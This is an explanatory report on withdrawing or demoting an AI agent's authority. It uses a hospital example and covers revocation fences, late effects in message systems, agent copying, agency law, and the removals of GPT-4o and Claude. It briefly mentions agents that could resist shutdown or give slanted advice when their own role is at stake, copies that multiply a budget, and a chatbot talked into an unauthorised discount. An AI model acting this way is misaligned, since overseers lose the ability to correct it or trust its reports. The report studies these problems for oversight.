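Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 randomly generated networks of 80 agents. They withdrew between two and four delegations at once, choosing ones that led to agents with several sources of authority. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases, with an average of 0.24 missed agents per case and a maximum of 5. The researchers chose withdrawals where the error can occur, so the rate for ordinary withdrawals may be much lower.

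### How much the simple methods get wrong

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building AI agents, to see whether agents share authority outside invented examples. In 13 of them, at least one agent received authority from more than one parent, and in 8 the sharing crossed an organisational boundary.

They then replayed withdrawals on these workflows. In 320 cases, the agent losing one delegation still had another. VERA left the agent running in all 320, while cutting off everything downstream stopped it every time. The method that stopped at the organisation's boundary missed someone in all 880 cases where the correct target extended beyond it.

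The workflows ran on real software, but the researchers designed them, so the 13 in 25 figure doesn't measure how often sharing occurs in companies or hospitals. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one parent. This suggests that sharing is common in the structure of such software. It is weaker evidence about authority, because two steps in a program can lead to a third without either granting it any permission.

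A simple cascade can wrongly cut off many agents. In generated networks, the average ranged from 5.9 agents in a sparse network of 100 to 79.7 in a denser network of 2,000, or about 6% and 4% of the agents. The larger count mostly reflects the larger network. Liu and colleagues describe the generated networks as stress tests and do not use them to estimate how often the error happens in practice. A simple cascade could also wrongly cut off agents in a hospital that has only six, but these figures don't indicate how many.

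### Programs that need the agent's output

Even a correct revocation can break other software. Suppose the hospital's blood bank has a program that forecasts demand from the intake agent's order confirmations. The intake agent's authority should end on day 90, and VERA would correctly revoke it then. The forecasting program never had any authority over laboratory orders, so it isn't in the delegation network. On day 91 it has no new confirmations to read, and its forecasts start to become less accurate.

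The hospital needs to know which programs use the agent's authority and which use its output, and VERA can help only with the first kind. Missing confirmations may not cause an error message. If the forecasting program treats an empty file as "no orders today", staff could run short of blood before anyone connects the shortage with the demotion.

Sharma and Shah propose a design that would reduce this dependence. A program requests a stable capability, such as "route a laboratory order", without naming the agent that will provide it. The hospital could then replace the agent with another program or a technician without rewriting every program that makes requests. They present this as an architecture for others to build and test. The design would help the blood bank only if the technician also produced confirmations in the same format and in time for the forecast.

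### Why a revoked token does not prove that authority has ended

Even if the hospital knows exactly which agents should lose their power, it still has to find out whether they have lost it. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample that applies to the hospital with small changes.

On day 89 the agent uses its emergency powers to reserve 40 test slots at the regional laboratory and queues a request for the scheduler to confirm them. On day 90 an administrator cancels the agent's emergency task and receives a notice that the cancellation succeeded. She revokes the token the task used and checks that the task's process has ended. That evening the scheduler reads the queued request and confirms the slots.

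The cancellation notice shows only that a system accepted the request to cancel or tried to act on it, and the dead process shows that one program has stopped. The revoked token shows that its issuer will no longer accept it, but the agent may have used it to create other credentials, and a system that has already accepted some work may never check the token again. All three are possible while the message is still in the queue, so together they don't prove that the agent's emergency authority has ended.

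Deleting the scheduler would prevent the booking, but it would also stop the scheduler's ordinary work for the laboratory manager. Leaving it alone would let it use the manager's authority to finish the agent's booking. Zhu and Wang would allow the booking only if the manager's authority alone is sufficient for it and the system switches that exact booking to her authority in a single recorded step.

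### What would count as proof

Zhu and Wang call the condition the hospital wants "root-scoped authorization quiescence". In plain terms, the withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything new, even if the same software continues to work under other grants. They propose a procedure for establishing it:

1. A central record retires the emergency grant, so nobody can issue further authority under it.
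2. Every system that can carry out the agent's work installs a "fence", a check at the last possible moment that rejects anything relying on the retired grant.
3. Each system reports what it accepted before installing its fence and what is still unfinished.
4. A verifier matches every message that one system sent with proof that another accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

The matching is necessary because a message can be in transit between two systems when both report that they have nothing left. The hospital's system might check its outgoing queue just before sending a request, and the regional laboratory's might check its incoming queue just before receiving it. Both reports would be true even though a request was still on its way.

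The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and nothing relying on the old grant can take effect. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something still active, such as the queued booking. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier never returns "quiescent" just because it has received no response or waited a long time.

An indeterminate verdict may be permanent. If the regional laboratory's system cannot report its unfinished work, install a fence or enforce an expiry date, the hospital can't tell whether the system has finished or still holds a delayed booking. An administrator under pressure to close the incident will be tempted to record this as "probably finished". I think the procedure's most useful feature is that it doesn't allow this.

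Zhu and Wang tested it on 17 cases, and all came out as they had specified. In the central comparison, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still went through in both cases with only a cancellation notice, and in the one case where the central record had retired the grant without a fence. The fence blocked the action in both basic cases, after a restart, and when a program was working from an outdated record. Two cases with missing evidence correctly remained indeterminate.

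The test suite is small and ran locally, with harmless records in place of real effects. Zhu and Wang also wrote the expected answers. The comparison is good evidence that the fence is what blocks a late action. The results show that their software follows its design, but not that hospitals, laboratories and suppliers could all install compatible fences.

A positive verdict would establish only that the emergency authority has ended. It would not establish that earlier actions had been rolled back, and samples that went to the wrong laboratory on day 60 would still be there. It also would not establish that the business task is complete. Finally, it would be no evidence that the laboratory can keep running without the agent, so a hospital could prove that the authority has ended on the same morning its laboratory stops working.

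### Late effects in widely used software

There is stronger evidence that late effects can occur in real systems. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested several programs that organisations already use, including Kafka and NATS, which carry messages between programs, and Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers.

In the Kafka test, Santos-Grueiro paused a request after the system had approved it, revoked the permission, waited until every server had applied the revocation, and then released the request. Kafka still wrote the message in all 10 trials. In all 30 Kubernetes trials, the system saved a change under a permission that no longer existed. In NATS, the queue could report that nothing was stored or pending, but work it had already handed out produced a message in all 30 trials.

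These systems were behaving as their documentation describes. They check permission some time before they carry out the work, and the revocation arrived in between. When Santos-Grueiro moved the protection to the last point where the effect could be prevented, the unwanted effects no longer occurred in any of the three tests, and the legitimate work still finished.

The counts look alarming because he deliberately held each request in the gap between approval and action. He also chose the cases for variety, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. In normal use the gap may be very short, but an agent can make it much longer, for example by approving on day 89 a delivery that another program will order on day 95.

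### Replacing, copying or restoring the agent

The reservations, jobs and messages that the agent created in other systems would remain even if operators demoted it by reinstalling the version that sorted alerts before the attack. Reinstalling that version would restore the agent's earlier software and perhaps its earlier memory, so the restored agent might have no record of what it had created.

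In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to an earlier saved state. In all 10 trials, the agent repeated an action it had already completed, compared with none of 10 trials without a restore. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. At the hospital, the equivalent would be ordering the same extra capacity twice.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, warns that restoring an agent may also restore permissions that had been revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll an agent back, so there has been little opportunity to study the problem.

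Removing part of the agent's history is not enough to undo its influence either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of temporary data left on the server running the AI model after an agent abandoned a line of work. The data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

Copying an agent can also multiply its authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200 units without either exceeding its own limit. Similarly, if an administrator activates a new version of an agent and the system crashes before disabling the old one, both can act.

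One proposed solution is to keep permissions in an external record that the agent cannot edit. Copies of the agent must divide what remains of the original budget. Replacing the agent activates the new version and disables the old one in the same step. A restored version counts as a new agent and inherits no authority from an earlier version, even if their code is identical. None of these changes returns spent money to the budget.

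The same external record makes the missing list less of a problem. Once someone revokes an agent's authority, any copy that depends on that authority fails its next permission check, even if the copy was offline at the time. The hospital would not have to find every copy, but it would have to make sure every important action goes through the check.

Zhu and Wang tested this on 32 cases, 14 that the system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. The system got all 32 right. A simpler rule that checks each new version against a fixed limit got 29 right, and missed an agent that split itself to copy its permissions. The designers again chose the cases themselves, and the simpler rules were their own simplified versions of rival methods. The prototype also doesn't verify the identity of whoever gives it instructions, which a real hospital would need it to do.

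Removing the current agent's permissions seems a safer way to demote it than restoring an old version, because the agent that reserved the 40 slots may at least have a record of them.

### How uncertainty delays demotion

Uncertainty about other software affects the cost formula even if nothing breaks. In the earlier example, demoting the agent on day 90 gains the hospital 5 units a day, which leaves it 725 units ahead over a year after subtracting the lock-in cost.

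Now suppose managers believe there is a 10% chance that an unknown program depends on the agent and that its failure would cost 10,000 units. This adds 1,000 to the expected cost of demotion, which turns the gain of 725 into an expected loss of 275. Waiting then looks better, and it is easy to defend because nobody can prove that the program doesn't exist.

Waiting doesn't tell managers whether any program would break if they demoted the agent. If none would, postponing demotion by 30 days gives up 150 units of benefit. It also adds about 390 to the lock-in cost, if that cost keeps rising by 13 a day. After two postponements, demotion would no longer produce a net benefit within the year, even if managers were certain that nothing would break. The agent may also be creating new connections during the delay, which would increase the uncertainty.

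Investigating would be better. If a check could reveal for certain whether the program exists, the hospital would have a 90% chance of going ahead and gaining 725 units, so the check would be worth up to about 650 units. A short planned outage might reveal some of these dependencies, and so might asking the owners of nearby systems what their systems read from the agent.

Under-revocation can also make demotion look pointless. Suppose 6 of the 25 units of daily harm come from the courier agent, which would keep working after demotion because it uses a credential that nobody can find. Demotion would then remove only 19 units of harm a day, and the hospital would lose an advantage worth 20. The hospital would be worse off however long the demotion lasted, unless someone found the credential.

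None of these papers measured whether operators actually postpone demotion for such reasons. That they do is an inference from the costs, and the invented numbers make it look more exact than it is. But even careful managers could postpone demotion if they give some weight to an outage they can't rule out and choose not to pay for the work that would rule it out.

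## Contracts, promises and relationships that outlast the agent's authority

By day 90 the hospital's agent has dealt with dozens of outside firms. It has hired couriers, bought testing capacity, quoted prices and told a regional laboratory how much work to expect next month. Withdrawing its powers cancels none of this. Contracts the agent made while it had permission still bind the hospital, and the hospital may even be responsible for some of what the agent agrees to after its permission ends.

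The law on this subject developed around human agents. The closest decision about AI concerns an airline's chatbot whose powers nobody had withdrawn, so the decision applies to a demoted agent only by analogy.

### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from the main American summary of agency law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

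Suppose the hospital's purchasing director tells suppliers by email on day 1 that the agent will place orders during the recovery. Management has capped each order at $50,000, but the email doesn't mention the cap. If the agent then orders $80,000 of testing capacity, it exceeds its actual authority, but the supplier can still argue that the hospital gave it good reason to accept the order.

The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a merchant may see only a request from a recognised account, not the instructions behind it. A technical permission also does not settle what the principal authorised. In the firm's example, a user tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery, all within its spending limit. The purchase passes every check in the system, but the user can still deny having agreed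 to it.

A principal can normally end an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, whatever they agreed earlier. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, this does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until an outsider dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority.

On day 91 the answer may therefore differ between suppliers. A supplier that read the hospital's notice on day 90 can no longer rely on the agent, but one that the hospital forgot to tell probably can. A harder case is a supplier that learned on day 1 that the agent's powers would last 30 days. Its belief that the agent had authority should have become unreasonable on day 31. But the agent kept ordering after each renewal and the hospital kept paying, so the supplier could argue that the hospital's conduct led it to ignore the date.

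The rule protects outsiders because they can't inspect the hospital's permissions, while the hospital can tell them what has changed. English courts were already applying it in 1879, when *Drew v Nunn* held that a man had to pay a trader who had dealt with his agent without knowing that the man's insanity had ended the agent's actual authority.

Suppliers may find a demotion harder to notice than a shutdown. If the hospital shut the agent down, its messages would stop and suppliers would notice. A demoted agent keeps running under the same name and account, and it may still write to a supplier about a security alert. Keeping its identity constant, as Microsoft advises, helps the hospital's auditors but gives outsiders no sign that its role has shrunk.

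### Notice at machine speed

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that ordinary notice can't keep pace with an AI agent that deals with many counterparties at machine speed, and that the principal stays exposed until the notice arrives. The exposure is roughly the agent's rate of making commitments multiplied by the time notice takes. If the hospital's agent makes 20 commitments an hour and suppliers take 24 hours to act on an email, it could make as many as 480 before they do. A human buyer who places 8 orders a day would make 8 in that time.

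The hospital's purchasing system would block most of these once an administrator revoked the permission. The danger comes from channels the permission doesn't control, such as an emailed promise or a queued job that nobody has found.

Their remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each AI agent would have an entry in a legal registry that ties it to a responsible person or organisation, and would present a credential with every significant act. A revocation would go directly to each counterparty's credential-checking software. A counterparty that missed the message would stop accepting the credential when it expired. With a 15-minute credential, the hospital's possible commitments would fall from 480 to 5. The parties could also agree in advance that a revocation sent this way counts as notice.

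The claim about ordinary notice is slightly too strong, since a hospital can email 200 suppliers in seconds. The delay comes from an incomplete list of suppliers and the time people take to read the message. AULA would help with the reading, and with the list for suppliers that had joined the system. Legislation would determine whether a registry entry gave notice to anyone else. Blycha and colleagues are proposing their own design and list empirical validation among the open questions.

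AULA includes a measure close to demotion. If ending an agent's authority completely would cause significant loss, AULA's designers would instead narrow the agent's scope, with notice periods the parties had agreed on beforehand.

### How the law treats software that makes promises

The hospital's AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Under the Restatement, an agent has to consent to act for the principal, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that software doesn't agree to anything. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that an agent must be a "person", meaning an individual, an organisation with legal capacity or a government body. According to *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an AI system can't form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence, so whoever deploys it is legally responsible.

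A supplier can still recover its losses, as a Canadian passenger did. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within days, but the airline refused to grant it.

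In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all of it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

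Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline failed to take reasonable care over a misleading statement and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. He did not find that the chatbot had authority to offer the fare. But the damages were the difference between the full and reduced fares, so Moffatt ended up about as well off as if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer.

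A hospital supplier might have up to three ways of making its case.

| Legal route | What the supplier has to show | What it could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | The hospital's words or conduct gave it a reasonable belief that the agent could place the order | The contract itself |
| Estoppel | It justifiably changed its position, and the hospital carelessly caused the belief or knew of it and did not correct it | Compensation for relying on the order |
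| Negligent misrepresentation | The hospital took too little care over a misleading statement, and the supplier reasonably relied on it | Compensation for its loss |

Estoppel fits the situation on day 91 well, because the hospital knows that suppliers have been taking the agent's orders and might commit themselves further. If it doesn't take reasonable steps to tell them that the agent's authority has ended, it risks liability even if a court decides that software can't have apparent authority.

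In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa would apply apparent authority directly to chatbots, because businesses choose to deploy them and can supervise them, while customers can't tell which promises are authorised. She rejects the objection that liability would discourage innovation, arguing that an innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers doesn't deserve a subsidy.

The customer's belief must still be reasonable. Hinojosa describes a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed a large order. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a Reddit post and no court considered it, but a customer who has to work that hard for a discount probably knows the business wouldn't approve.

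*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent for a dispute between companies. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, and Rivers saw no reason why a passenger should check one part of a website against another. A judge might expect more checking from a laboratory that received an unusually large order from an AI agent at midnight.

### Why revocation has more to do when the agent is software

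The law assumes that the principal can dismiss the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that bases the principal's right of control on a continuing capacity to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and revoke its authority. Operational dependence weakens that capacity but does not change the right.

On enforcement, Kolt similarly argues that ending an AI agent's role may be costly or impractical in a high-stakes setting where it would cause significant economic losses, or if the agent can resist shutdown. A hospital with four technicians left would face such losses even if its agent were perfectly obedient. Other ways of disciplining a human agent, such as fines, loss of a licence or a damaged reputation, have no obvious effect on software, so the hospital has to rely more on revocation than it would with a human buyer.

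Emergencies can also widen what a human agent may do. Kolt explains that an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, except in an emergency when it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. By analogy, the hospital's agent would have had better grounds for taking on a courier agent on day 1, when the telephones were down, than on day 60, when it could have asked for consent.

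### Sorting the agent's commitments

The hospital can *honour* a commitment, *transfer* it to another organisation that can use it, *renegotiate* its terms, *compensate* the other side for ending it, or *repudiate* it, which means refusing to perform and accepting the consequences. Most of the agent's commitments will be single van trips and routine tests that the hospital can let go ahead. Suppose five others need a decision.

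The earlier cost formula included 80 units for unwinding the agent's commitments on day 90. This table shows one way to reach that figure. The numbers are invented. Each is what the hospital would lose, including goodwill, by choosing that option. The smallest loss in each row is in bold.

| Commitment | Honour | Transfer | Renegotiate | Compensate | Repudiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed deal: test kits, delivered and paid for | **0** | 6 | 10 | – | – |
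| Contract still to be performed: courier service until day 180 | 70 | 50 | **40** | 55 | 75 |
| Reservation: 40 test slots on day 95 | 20 | **8** | 12 | 15 | 25 |
| Offer under negotiation: six months of reagents, open until day 97 | 45 | 40 | 15 | 5 | **2** |
| Informal expectation: first call on the hospital's overflow tests | 45 | 35 | **30** | 38 | 60 |

Honouring every commitment would cost the hospital 180 units, and keeping the test kits while repudiating the rest would cost 162. The hospital can reduce the cost to 80 only if someone looks at each commitment separately.

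The completed deal needs no action, because the hospital has the kits and the supplier has been paid. Reselling the kits would lose 6 units for no purpose.

The courier contract still binds the hospital after the agent's demotion, because the agent had permission to make it. If the hospital sends out fewer samples from now on, it will be paying for vans it doesn't need. The courier firm would probably prefer a shorter contract to a dispute, so renegotiating is cheaper than buying out the contract. To transfer it, the hospital would usually need the firm's consent and another customer to take it over. A clause ending the contract when the agent's emergency role ended would have made all of this easier.

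A reservation loses its value quickly. A neighbouring hospital could use the 40 slots if it heard about them on day 92, but by the afternoon of day 95 no one can use them. Simply failing to send the samples is the worst choice because it wastes capacity that other patients needed.

The offer is the most urgent because the hospital can usually withdraw it at little cost until the supplier accepts. If nobody finds the offer and the supplier accepts on day 96, the hospital has a six-month contract. Honouring it would cost 45 units instead of 2 and raise the total from 80 to 123. So the hospital should look for open offers before dealing with the contracts, even though the contracts are easier to find.

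The informal expectation may have no legal force, but breaking it would do the hospital a surprising amount of harm. The agent has sent the regional laboratory its overflow tests for two months and told its manager to expect more, and the manager has hired a night technician. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how AI agents induce this kind of reliance by issuing confirmations, placing holds and making representations. The hospital might win in court if it walked away, but its fallback plan needs the same laboratory to take orders by telephone from day 91. Reducing the overflow gradually over two months would do less harm than losing the laboratory's help.

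### Why compensating for an action does not undo it

Some of the agent's commitments are connected. On day 88 it reserved the 40 slots, booked a van to deliver the samples, paid a deposit, and told surgeons by email that results would arrive by noon on day 95. Anyone reversing the arrangement has to deal with all four steps.

Software engineers have a standard method for this, which *POLAR* (2026) credits to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. In their 1987 paper "Sagas" they proposed splitting a long operation into smaller transactions, *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, and pairing each with a compensating transaction, *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>*n*</sub>. If the process fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

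*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*k*</sub>, *C*<sub>*k*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

At the hospital, the compensating actions would be to send the surgeons a correction, ask for the deposit back, cancel the van and release the slots, in that order.

A database can undo a failed transaction because it owns all the data and can restore the old values. Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *AtomicFaaS* that nobody can do this across services that belong to different organisations. The original effects stay visible until the compensation runs, so a surgeon may already have moved an operation to the afternoon of day 95. Some effects, such as a sent email, are irreversible. Even a successful compensation restores only an equivalent state. The laboratory gets its 40 slots back on day 90, after turning other hospitals away for two days.

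A compensation is also a new action that can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensation needs its own permissions. If an administrator revokes the agent's purchasing power at nine o'clock, the agent can't cancel the van at five past. The hospital should either have the agent cancel what it can beforehand, under supervision, or give a member of staff the power to cancel.

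Heisterberg and colleagues tested what happens when a program that can reverse its own actions is terminated. Their program booked trips by making reservations, taking a payment and sending a confirmation email. In one version, the instructions for reversing these steps were part of the program itself. When an outside service refused a request, that version reversed its earlier steps, except for any email it had already sent. When the researchers terminated it partway through, it reversed nothing, because the instructions were lost with it.

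Their own system, AtomicFaaS, records each outgoing call in a separate log before sending it, and runs the compensations from outside the program. It also holds back emails until everything else has succeeded. No effects remained after a failure in any run, and the system added about a thousandth of a second to each call. The outside services were simulated and each run lasted a fraction of a second, so the result doesn't show how well anyone could reverse a courier contract after six weeks. It is still good evidence for keeping the instructions for cancelling a commitment outside the agent.

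*SagaLLM* (2025) extends the idea to groups of AI agents. It saves the inputs, outputs, reasoning and context of each step so that another program can compensate for that step even if the original agent is unavailable. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM leaves some of this work to a language model, which may make things up. That would be a serious fault in a program that cancels a hospital's orders.

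These methods also assume that something went wrong during the job. At the hospital, every step succeeded, and management later changed its mind about who should have the power to take such steps. The survey *Always-On Agents* found no work that measures how well anyone can reverse an agent's outside actions after its authority has lapsed.

### Trust in the agent and the return of GPT-4o

Besides contracts, the agent has built up trust and informal arrangements. The dispatcher at the regional laboratory has found that its orders are accurate and its payments prompt, so she no longer phones to check the orders. She has also told it that she will take late samples on Thursdays if she hears by noon. On day 91 a hospital technician takes over. The dispatcher starts checking orders again, and the technician doesn't find out about the Thursday arrangement until after missing the noon deadline.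 The service slows down even if the technician is as skilled as ever.

The hospital can hand over the agent's notes, if someone has asked for them, but not the dispatcher's trust in the agent. How much such trust matters between firms is a guess, because the evidence on attachment to AI comes mostly from chatbot users. The best-documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), there was no transition period, and customers lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Thousands of users complained, some about the quality of GPT-5's answers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back while the company watched how many used it. On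 12 August he wrote that GPT-4o was available to all paid users by default, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

GPT-4o stayed for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It said it had since worked on both in newer models. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

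In a service with hundreds of millions of users, a 0.1% share would be hundreds of thousands of people. Some kept campaigning. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that one supporter had just published a proposal asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others could run it. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. That access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

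*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of the protesters' posts and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Only 93 posts, about 6%, expressed both such attachment and a practical dependence on the model. One user called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts. About 11% concerned collective action to keep the model, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance. Both collections cover only people who joined the argument, so they can't show how most users felt.

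*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment makes later safety updates politically or commercially harder, and that companies may keep such models running longer than they should. The August reversal partly supports this, since OpenAI restored a model within a day of removing it. But the second withdrawal went ahead despite the protests. By then, OpenAI had tried to give the newer models what people missed, which reduced what users stood to lose, and users had had six months to move their work, which reduced lock-in. A hospital could prepare for a similar transition by giving the regional laboratory a human contact several weeks before demoting the agent.

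The comparison is limited. These were mostly individuals attached to a consumer chatbot, GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced outright. It had no emergency powers, and no patients were waiting for its results. The hospital's suppliers and ward staff would probably be more like the business users, who wanted notice and a working replacement, than the users who felt they had lost a companion.

### Departing human officials leave commitments too

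In legal terms, an AI agent's commitments are mostly nothing new. When a purchasing manager retires, her contracts stay in force, and some suppliers keep calling her for months. Companies have dealt with this for centuries, which is why rules on apparent authority exist. The differences that might matter are the number of commitments, the speed at which the agent makes them, the state of the records, and whether anyone can explain the commitments afterwards.

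The clearest of these is the number of commitments open at any moment, which is roughly the rate at which the agent makes them multiplied by how long each one lasts. If a human buyer makes 8 a day and each lasts two days, 16 are open when she leaves. At five minutes each, her successor can review them in 80 minutes. An agent that makes 20 an hour around the clock leaves 960, which would take 80 hours to review. Almost all of them would be routine, but somebody has to find the open reagent offer among them within a week.

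Notice is more urgent when the agent works fast, as in the example of the 480 possible commitments. The hospital could reduce the number left open by slowing the agent down before demoting it. If the agent makes only 2 commitments an hour in its last three days, it will leave 96 open instead of 960.

The complaint about poor records is weaker. Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to log their activities automatically and in detail, and few purchasing managers keep such records. A retiring manager may have made promises over lunch that nobody wrote down. But the agent's log may include a message to the regional laboratory without marking it as a promise. If the agent had to enter each new commitment in a register, with the counterparty, the end date and the way to cancel it, the hospital would probably know more about the agent's commitments than it does about those made by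 its human staff.

Staff may be able to phone a former manager to ask what she meant, but she may also have died or joined a competitor. A demoted agent is still running, so staff can ask it directly, which is an advantage of demotion over replacement. However, its answer may be a plausible reconstruction instead of a memory, and some AI models give slanted advice when their own role is at stake. The vendor may also have changed the model since. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved users' old conversations to newer models, which could read GPT-4o's messages but had not written them.

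A human agent also has something to lose. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, human agents can be personally liable to the principal for breaching their duties, and to outsiders for negligence or misrepresentation. A purchasing manager who promised more than she was authorized to could lose her job, her reputation and some of her own money. An AI agent has no assets, so a supplier harmed by its promises has to seek compensation from the hospital or the vendor.

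## The removal of Claude from US military systems in 2026

In 2026, during a war, the US military stopped using Claude, an AI model that many of its staff relied on. President Trump ordered its removal in February, and Pentagon officials confirmed in October that its use had ended. The case is only an analogy for revoking an AI agent's emergency powers, but it involved real deadlines and users, many of whom wanted to keep Claude.

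### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, before any rival, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic got it there by working with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which supplies data software to the military. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The military also had ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, but only for unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anyone who wanted a language model for classified material therefore had to use Claude.

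One important use of Claude was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help analyze intelligence and choose targets. In early March, Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its software.

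The Pentagon's leaders seem not to have recognised how much they depended on Claude until January. US forces had just captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. An anonymous senior official told Axios that the question implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

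Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later said on a podcast that he had worried that a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software during the next raid. He took the problem to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and it was "a whoa moment" for the leadership (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

In the hospital example, managers who discover that they depend on the agent become less willing to demote it. Pentagon leaders who made the same discovery wanted to reduce their dependence, because they did not trust the supplier to keep the software running on their terms. Michael's solution was to have several suppliers on identical terms, which would reduce the military's reliance on Anthropic without reducing its reliance on AI.

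### The dispute and the order to stop

Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that attack without human approval, and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It held that the law and the military, not a private company, should determine how the software was used. Officials also argued that negotiating each use separately was unworkable and that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

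On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Pentagon is also much larger than most agencies, which may explain some of the extra time, but the difference is still good evidence that dependence delayed the removal, even before any deadline was missed.

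Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March. Anthropic sued, and a California judge ruled for it in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But a Washington appeals court upheld a parallel designation by 2 to 1 in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

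### Claude in the Iran war

Within days of the order, the United States was at war with Iran and its forces were using Claude. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to go through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than a human analyst could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days, though he did not say how much of that analysis Claude did.

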